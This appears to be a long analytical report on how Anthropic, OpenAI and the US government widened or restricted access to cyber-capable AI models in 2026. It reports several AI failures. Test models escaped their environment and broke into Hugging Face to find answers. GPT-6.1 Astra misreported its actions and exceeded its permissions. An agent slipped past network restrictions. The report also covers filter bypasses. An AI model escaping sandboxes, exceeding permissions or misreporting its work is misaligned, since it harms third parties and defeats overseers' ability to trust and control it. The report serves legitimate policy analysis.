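All this assumes, as Commey's model does, that the window ends when open weights are released. Fable 5 was a hosted model with filters, so its release on 9 June gave attackers the hacking abilities of Mythos only if they could defeat those filters. If the filters failed at once, the chance was 46%. If they held completely, the window stayed open until attackers found a substitute elsewhere, and the chance rises towards 81%, the figure for a window that never closes. The safeguards on Fable 5 were therefore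 part of the head start, and every later decision to loosen them affects how long it lasts.

By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said that the bottleneck had moved to checking these findings, reporting them to the software's maintainers and installing repairs. Users remain exposed until a repair is installed, and publishing one can help attackers for a while because it shows them where the flaw was. Axios describes a test in which Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes.

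Commey recommends tying the end of a defender-first window to things defenders have achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems. Anthropic instead tied it to the quality of its own filters. That is defensible as long as the filters work, because defenders can keep patching while the filters block misuse. But it means Anthropic could open the model to the public without knowing whether defenders had finished patching.

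### Access after the public release

On 21 August Anthropic let Enterprise customers use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code. Customers receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because someone who can talk to the model can try to steer it towards an attack. The company also announced plans to build Mythos 5 into other firms' security products with the same restriction, and a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

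A defender usually wants a repaired program and an attacker wants a way in, so a product can supply the repair without the way in. OpenAI could not separate the uses of voice cloning like this, because a legitimate customer and a fraudster want the same recording. The separation is imperfect, since a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic says the scans are for code the customer owns, but much of the world's important software is open source, and anyone can copy it.

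The Cyber Verification Program widened access to the model itself. Anthropic first mentioned the program in a footnote to the April announcement, as a way for security professionals to apply for exemption from filters it had not yet launched. By August the program gave vetted teams looser filters, but only on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic divided it into three tiers, added Mythos 5.1, and said that the Glasswing partners, who had originally joined by invitation, would move to the Specialized Access tier.

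Each tier also includes "new models moving forward", so a team that Anthropic has approved can gain capabilities with every release. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) five weeks later. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was relaxing the public filters it had tightened in July. Digital Pakistan, a regional news site, reported that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false alarms per session than before. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If the additional requests that get through are all harmless, the filters have become more precise and attackers gain nothing. Anthropic says the filters are as robust as before. The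 UK institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but testing the model does not by itself show how well the filters work.

Anthropic also loosened its rules on monitoring. In June it announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Many businesses dislike having their data stored, and by the autumn the company was developing a system that would monitor the data on the customer's own servers. That system was still in a private beta in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, until the system is ready, eligible members of the verification programme who already have an agreement that Anthropic will store none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has vetted these customers, but it made the exception before the new system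 was generally available, and for the version of the model with fewer filters.

This seems to fit the first-step view better than anything in the June launch does. Businesses already using Claude had a requirement that conflicted with a safeguard, and Anthropic accommodated them.

### Why access kept growing

Anthropic planned some kind of general release from the start. In April it ruled out releasing Mythos Preview itself, but said it eventually wanted to let users deploy models of that class at scale, once it had better safeguards. Anthropic intended to widen access before Glasswing had created any customers or habits, whereas OpenAI drew up its schedule for GPT-2 only after the first step of that release. Anthropic gave no date, however, so its intention doesn't explain why the release came in June.

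Revenue probably helps to explain the timing, though the evidence here doesn't show that it decided the date. During the limited stage, Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of usage to a small group, whereas it could sell Fable 5 to everyone at twice the price of Opus. The company released Fable 5 before it had enough computing capacity to include it permanently in subscriptions, and wrote that it would rather give subscribers access sooner than later. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* adds that selective access also let both companies make money from restricted models as they considered selling shares to the public.

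Expected competition could have had the same effect. No rival seems to have had an equivalent in April. Epoch AI, a research group that collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, judged Mythos Preview a major advance in writing exploits. In June, Fable 5 also beat OpenAI's and Google's public models in Anthropic's own tests. The outside-pressure view predicts that a developer will widen access around the time substitutes appear, but Anthropic did so before they appeared. It may have wanted to release a public version before its rivals could, as Boehm thought.

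Anthropic presented the coming rivals as a reason to help defenders. That is a good reason for adding partners in June, the scans in August and the application scheme in October, all of which gave defenders abilities they lacked. It is a much weaker reason for releasing Fable 5, because Anthropic had removed most of those abilities from it. Fable 5 mainly served people who wanted a better model for programming, research and office work.

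By June, organisations that Anthropic had left out had spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. The expansion that month brought in governments as well as companies. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools.

Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, found no African government, operator or university among the programme members he could identify, although NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were included. He argues that Africa suffers most while the model is scarce, because it has no access to the controlled version and no protection from the uncontrolled ones that will follow. Building its own model would take years, and by Anthropic's forecast it had 6 to 12 months. He urges African states to join arrangements for sharing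 intelligence about threats, adopt European rules and negotiate with the companies that hold the models. Gorsky wrongly dates the start of the programme to autumn 2025, but this does not affect his argument.

This demand fits the first premise of the first-step view, that giving some people a capability makes others want it. Defenders outside Glasswing had good reason to feel exposed. Some of the demand would have arisen anyway. The industry had already learned from the March leak what Mythos could do, and investors reacted to the leak before Anthropic announced Glasswing.

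Reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview are a weak explanation for the widening. Anthropic did not cite them as a reason for any of these steps. A company can cut off an intruder who reaches a model it hosts, whereas Meta could do nothing about the copies of LLaMA once they had spread. If anything, such an intrusion is a reason to check partners more carefully, and Anthropic did attach security requirements to the June expansion.

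Anthropic said that several weeks of work with the first partners had informed the June expansion, and it chose new members from industries that the first group had covered poorly. The partners' success at finding flaws showed that the model was useful to defenders. The backlog of repairs was a reason both for and against wider access. More organisations could share the work of patching, but releasing a powerful hacking tool is more dangerous while many known flaws remain unrepaired.

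If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview in-house that spring, it would probably still have released something like Fable 5 in the middle of 2026, because the filters, the trials on other models and the commercial case did not depend on Glasswing. Glasswing did more to widen access to Mythos itself. The first partners' results gave Anthropic evidence that defenders could use the model well, and their access gave others a reason to ask for the same.

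## OpenAI's cyber access tiers in 2026

OpenAI opened its trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026, two months before Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It took applications from the start, and individuals could apply by proving who they were. Anthropic first gave Mythos to organisations it had chosen, and only later let security teams apply for it.

OpenAI planned its trusted access programme before it had a model that clearly needed one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, it was already preparing the programme for qualifying users in December 2025. Its models' scores in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice systems, had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. On 5 February it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework,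 the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. It applied this rating as a precaution, telling Fortune (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

The programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber, was meant to deal with ambiguous requests. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in code may want to repair it or break into it, and a filter strict enough to stop attackers also stops programmers making repairs. OpenAI would relax its filters for people it had verified but still forbid them to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that other developers would soon offer many models with such abilities, some with open weights, so defenders should get good ones first. Its case for a limited release thus rested partly on the outside-pressure view.

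On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers and a model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could look for malware and weaknesses in compiled software without the source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that a company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promises to widen access on the basis of evidence. But the evidence it describes is mostly about applicants, such as proof of identity and signs of good faith, whereas the learning view depends on evidence about what people do with the model.

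### What Blue and Red require and permit

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed that spring for a smaller group of closely checked users. On 10 August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a larger project called Daybreak, into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for ordinary defensive work and Daybreak Red for people who attack systems with the owner's permission. The table gives the rules as of November 2026, mainly from OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

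| Access | What OpenAI requires | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | An ordinary account | Secure code review and patching, with all safeguards on |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals: age 18 or over, an identity check and hardware security keys. Organisations: verification of the business and a review of its suitability | Fewer refusals in work such as malware analysis and incident response, but only on some models |
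| Daybreak Red | Separate approval and single sign-on | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red access, approval for this model and, by default, API connections only from listed internet addresses | OpenAI's most capable model for finding and exploiting flaws |

Organisations may use either tier only for their own security work, and an administrator has to switch it on for named users or projects. Security companies and consultancies such as CrowdStrike and Accenture can serve clients through a separate partner programme. According to Shivam, in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, the partner does not hand the model to the client.

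The two tiers correspond to two layers of refusal: filters outside the model that screen requests, and refusals the model learned in training. When OpenAI introduced Blue, it removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, but left the trained refusals in place. For Red, it trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less.

OpenAI measured the difference on a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its filters and 2.0% under Blue, so removing the filters barely affected this kind of work. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it could not verify these figures. The test did not cover incident response or code review, so it provides little evidence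 of how useful Blue is for those tasks.

The test measured whether a model would attempt a task, not how well it did it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the cyber model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at several tasks but did worse at finding flaws and writing them up. Sol also did best on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns. Much of the benefit to Red customers in August was that the model would attempt the work.

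### More users, more permitted work, a stronger model

Access widened in all three of the ways that Stein-Perlman's list would lead us to look for.

The number of users is the hardest to track. OpenAI reported thousands of verified individuals in April and "thousands" of security professionals in November. Membership grew from the February pilot, but these figures don't show how much it grew after the spring. The company has since committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others that protect essential services, which should bring in members who could not otherwise pay.

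The growth in permitted work is much clearer. Between GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the share of advanced requests that the Red model refused or failed to complete fell from 42.7% to 5.0%. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5-Cyber refused a request for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Both thieves and the testers hired to imitate them need such programs. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5-Cyber, it listed credential theft among the activities it would continue to block, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. OpenAI still bans theft, but it now relies more on knowing who its customers are to enforce the ban.

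OpenAI said it made this change in response to researchers who kept getting refusals from the earlier model. Like the requests for commercial rights to DALL·E 2 images, this fits the first-step view. OpenAI also learned from the limited stage that its model was refusing legitimate work, but the August announcement gives no rate of misuse among Red customers, so we can't tell from it whether the earlier refusals had been preventing any harm.

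The tier's model also became more capable. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers and rated it "Critical", one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so for 166 with the same testing system. By then OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings, with proposed repairs, to the kernel's maintainers, and other fixes were still in progress. In a mock power plant run by the security company Dragos, the model found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages the plant's protective equipment.

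OpenAI plans to give GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers within weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber with Critical rating*. If it does, customers will have needed separate approval for the model only briefly, and organisations that joined Red to use a model rated High will have access to one rated Critical. Anthropic's verification programme likewise gives approved teams new models as they are released.

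### An accident that argued for both more and less access

The August expansion came weeks after the most serious accident OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer requests, on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI software, to look for the answers. Checking customers' identities would not have helped, because the models went beyond their task without any misuse by a customer.

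Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* notes that days before the expansion, OpenAI had slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that Astra would meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI was giving vetted users more freedom with one model while holding back a stronger one. The two decisions are consistent if the danger comes mainly from the model's ability, but less so if it comes from loosened refusals, which had been part of the test that went wrong.

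The accident was also an argument for wider access. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that responders to the break-in at Hugging Face had been unable to use frontier models, and that Blue closed this gap. He also warned that a model's guardrails had never been the way to control a defence.

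Before releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added a simulation of the accidental break-in to the model's training and tested whether the model would attack a decoy service outside its permitted area. Without any special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked the decoy in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. But on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber for a few customers, it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Red customer despite that model's worse record, presumably because it is less capable.

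### The complaint about Blue

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own tests support part of the complaint. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of a set of remote exploitation tasks, while GPT-6 Astra under Blue refused all of them, so even a weaker model that attempted them would be more useful for that kind of work.

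Blue also covers less of OpenAI's range than it did. In August, Blue removed the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, then the most advanced model OpenAI had released. It still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but Blue customers get the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models. The programme has grown, but OpenAI has kept Blue's limit at roughly the same level of capability while releasing more capable models.

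Defenders can download the same open-weight models as attackers and use them in the same way. But Blue doesn't give them the advantage over attackers that OpenAI said it started the programme to provide. Defenders who need that advantage can apply for Red, but small teams that do defensive work and can't show enough expertise or enough need to qualify lose the most.

OpenAI has responded to the concern about misuse mostly by checking accounts more strictly. From 1 June it required phishing-resistant logins, and from 1 September it required individual members to use hardware keys. With GPT-6 Cyber it added further identity requirements, closer monitoring for rule-breaking, and more frequent checks with OpenAI's systems during high-risk requests. Keys protect against criminals who steal a defender's account, but OpenAI has to rely on monitoring to detect a verified member who turns to crime.

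Some customers want OpenAI to store none of their data, which conflicts with monitoring. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might not be available to them. It now generally requires these customers to accept Private Safety Processing if they use Red through the API. Anthropic faced the same conflict with Mythos 5.2.

### Releasing a Critical model

The model that OpenAI had slowed in August came out on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

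The Preparedness Framework did not forbid this. Under its first version, from December 2023, OpenAI scored models after taking their safeguards into account. It could release only those that scored medium or lower, and further develop only those that scored high or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that rule with separate assessments of a model's capability and its safeguards. Before releasing a model rated High, OpenAI needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needed them during development as well, and OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

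OpenAI made this change 17 months before it rated any model Critical, so Astra did not prompt it. The 2025 rule is also consistent with OpenAI's actions in August, when it paused some of Astra's training and strengthened its protections. But the rule lets OpenAI decide when safeguards are sufficient. A Critical rating requires the company to make that judgement but does not prevent a release.

OpenAI released Astra widely while limiting one of its functions, as it had with preset voices. The public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to produce a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that demonstrates a flaw by using it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), some Daybreak organisations got the model first and paying users were to get it within days, but only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber abilities.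 A few days is too short to learn much from the first group, so OpenAI had to test Astra's safeguards mainly before the launch, which it delayed to do more testing.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the new model misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking first.

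Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count, and described a trade-off. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. That persistence makes an agent more useful, but it can also lead the agent to push past limits the user set on purpose.

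The planned widening stopped because of a bad result, as the learning view predicts. But the result came from internal tests, not from a limited release. OpenAI could have offered the model only to Red customers, as it does with its cyber models, but that would hardly have helped. A tier keeps a dangerous ability from people who would misuse it, but a model that exceeds its instructions does so for honest customers too.

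The decision stopped only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference soon afterwards. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI would keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate what went wrong, and train the model further with rewards for correct behaviour. Separately, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and other work involving tools on its most capable systems after an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions.

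In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and API customers, at token prices 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The model is again rated Critical for cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up the development of new AI), according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

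Customers therefore waited weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. That may have been long enough for the repair Jain described, since OpenAI kept the base model and meant to correct its behaviour with further training. To check, one could compare GPT-6.2 Astra's results with GPT-6.1 Astra's on the honesty and permission tests that the earlier model failed.

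## Government limits on Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own judgement. Earlier in 2026, the US government had slowed or reversed three releases that the developers wanted, using a legal order only once.

| Date in 2026 | What had to wait | How the government imposed the limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview for about 70 more organisations | Officials told Anthropic they objected | At least a month |
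| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were already in use | Export-control directive | 14 days for the first US users of Mythos 5, 19 days for Fable 5 |
| 26 June | Public release of GPT-5.6 | White House request to OpenAI | 13 days |

### The April objection

Within weeks of launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic wanted to expand it from about 50 organisations to about 120. The White House opposed the expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which draws on reports in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use of Mythos. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, was already using it.

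The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that officials including David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government, but gave no figures. Anthropic rationed Fable 5 among its subscribers in June for lack of capacity, so the officials' concern may have been justified, though 70 organisations need far less computing power than the general public.

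The worry about misuse had some recent support, because members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. But the worry about capacity does not depend on whether the 70 organisations were safe users, because a government that wants a scarce model for itself has a reason to keep out even trustworthy customers.

The US government was also seeking more access to Mythos for itself. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* describes talks about using Mythos in more federal agencies, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Energy and Treasury departments could have used it to look for weaknesses in the power grid and the financial system, a purpose similar to Glasswing's.

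The reason the objection ended is unclear. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, twice the number officials had opposed. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI the same day, and Anthropic later said it had been working with the government on the order's approach since about late April. This suggests the two sides negotiated a settlement. Anthropic's security requirements for the new members may also have helped.

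### A voluntary order, then a binding one

The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft of the order would have required developers to submit models for review 90 days before release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after Sacks, who had by then left his post, raised concerns. The version he signed invites developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences or clearance for AI models.

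Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. It also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

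According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a method Amazon's researchers had found to get past Fable 5's filters. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic later showed that several older models could find the same flaws.

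Officials could reasonably have wanted a few days to check that claim, since a mistake might have given a hostile state a powerful hacking tool. They had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

### Whether using a model counts as an export

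Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the directive. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if its product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

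Applying these rules to a hosted model was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The regulation also applies to particular countries, whereas the directive covered foreigners from every country.

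Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that a foreign laboratory could collect enough of Fable's answers to train a copy, even though users never see the weights. The essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from the program to the code.

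Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later without settling whether it had the power to impose them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and did not need to.

### Who got access back

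On 26 June Lutnick exempted a group of trusted partners, and more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's but did not mention Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The model with fewer filters therefore came back first, although the alarm had been about a way to bypass the other model's filters. This makes sense if the government trusted the first model's users more than it trusted any filter. The government still had some influence over who those users were after the controls ended, because Anthropic was coordinating with it on restoring Mythos 5 to the remaining Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

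Anthropic's new classifier blocked the Amazon technique, but it is unlikely to have been decisive in the restoration because, by Anthropic's account, government testers had already found the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its research.

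I think negotiation ended the suspension, and the classifier was something concrete both sides could agree on. Anthropic had a strong reason to settle because it was preparing to go public and, as Bove notes, investors would not like a company whose products the government might switch off at any time.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

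OpenAI's own results partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models roughly matches Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws, using about a third as many output tokens. The model also found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but did not turn them into a complete working attack, so OpenAI rated it below Critical.

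*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", and Fortune (2026) also describes the first users as approved by the government. If Altman was right, companies needed government approval to use GPT-5.6, but officials had published no criteria for granting it.

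This went further than the executive order, which let developers decline a review. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight. It said it was taking this temporary step as the strongest route to a wider release, and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after what it called a green light from the government. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had evaluated the model, and that OpenAI had sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. According to Smillie (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe any of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government's involvement made the model safer.

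Before the preview began, Altman told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later, and it came after 13 days. OpenAI had also planned two more weeks of testing by human experts. The government's request kept most customers waiting, but it seems to have added little to that timetable once the preview began.

### Lobbying and Chinese models

The government was already relaxing its limits when the loudest objections appeared. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that Sacks warned against departing from the president's strategy of winning the AI race by favouring innovation. In it, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky calls the interventions "hugely bearish" for investors, and Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argues that laboratories' competition to overtake one another has driven progress. But when the article appeared, Mythos 5 was already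 partly available again, and Altman had told staff when he hoped to release GPT-5.6. Lobbying may have hastened the end of both limits, but there is better evidence that Sacks helped to weaken the executive order in May.

Critics also argued that the limits would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. Axios cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If that is right, withholding American models did little to keep these abilities from attackers. But on 30 June Anthropic still claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model.

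Anthropic did use a narrower version of this argument, pointing out that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the flaws in Amazon's report. That probably helped in the talks, because it was directly relevant to the government's stated concern. The more powerful Kimi K3 cannot have ended any of these limits, since all three were over by the time it came out on 16 July.

### The argument over government approval

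One argument for giving the government a say is that a release earns money for the developer but could enable attacks on hospitals or power companies that never chose to use the model. Another is that intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a company does not. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, argues that private testing organisations cannot replace the government because they lack its capacity and security clearances.

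Anthropic protested against the directive but repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Mark Pincus, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that building was hard with "a moving target". But the AI founder Siméon Campos warned that laboratories might learn to game any benchmark used to decide whether they could release a model.

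Axios also quotes Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, who warned, "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market." Legion makes a more traditional civil-liberties objection in its lawsuit. It argues that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law largely exempts to protect free expression, so that barring foreigners from the model is more like banning a book than controlling the sale of a weapon.

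I think the case for some outside check is strong, but these episodes are poor examples of one. The letter that warned one company of the danger did not describe it, and the next company's customers depended on approvals that outsiders could not examine.

### Switching a model off and on again

Anthropic removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from use on the day the government ordered it to, which Meta could not have done with LLaMA. But the suspension of Fable 5 lasted only 19 days, and customers' dependence on the model may have made a longer one impossible.

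Customers objected to the limit on Fable 5, and one sued within 11 days. But few can have depended on the model heavily, because it had been available for only three days and they could still use Opus 4.8. The government also ended its limit on GPT-5.6 after 13 days, even though that model had no public users. This rough comparison suggests that most of the pressure to end the limits came from the developers' wish to sell a finished product and from worries about falling behind.

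It would be harder for a government to withdraw a model that businesses had used for a year and built into their products. Withdrawing it might stop a hospital's billing or a bank's fraud checks, so officials would probably need much stronger evidence of danger before they acted. Government agencies can also come to rely on a model, which gives them a reason to keep it running. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back.

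### No standing rule by December

The administration completed the voluntary review framework in August but gave the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. In Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said the administration was devising a "de facto licensing regime".

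Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with the most advanced capabilities and leaves out open ones. One practical reason is that a voluntary American scheme has no power over Chinese laboratories, which publish many of the best open models. But the exemption means that the wider release of open models gets the least scrutiny, even though mistakes there are the hardest to undo, since a developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall an open one.

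The government's testing centre is also in a weak position. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report, says the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director. A White House office recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more money.

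On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates they agreed on, including 31 December for hiring an outside auditor and 31 January 2027 for a meeting of an independent board committee. None of these commitments covers who may approve a wider release. Developers still decide that for themselves, unless the government persuades them to wait or tries another export order. They need no permits like those California requires of robotaxi companies.

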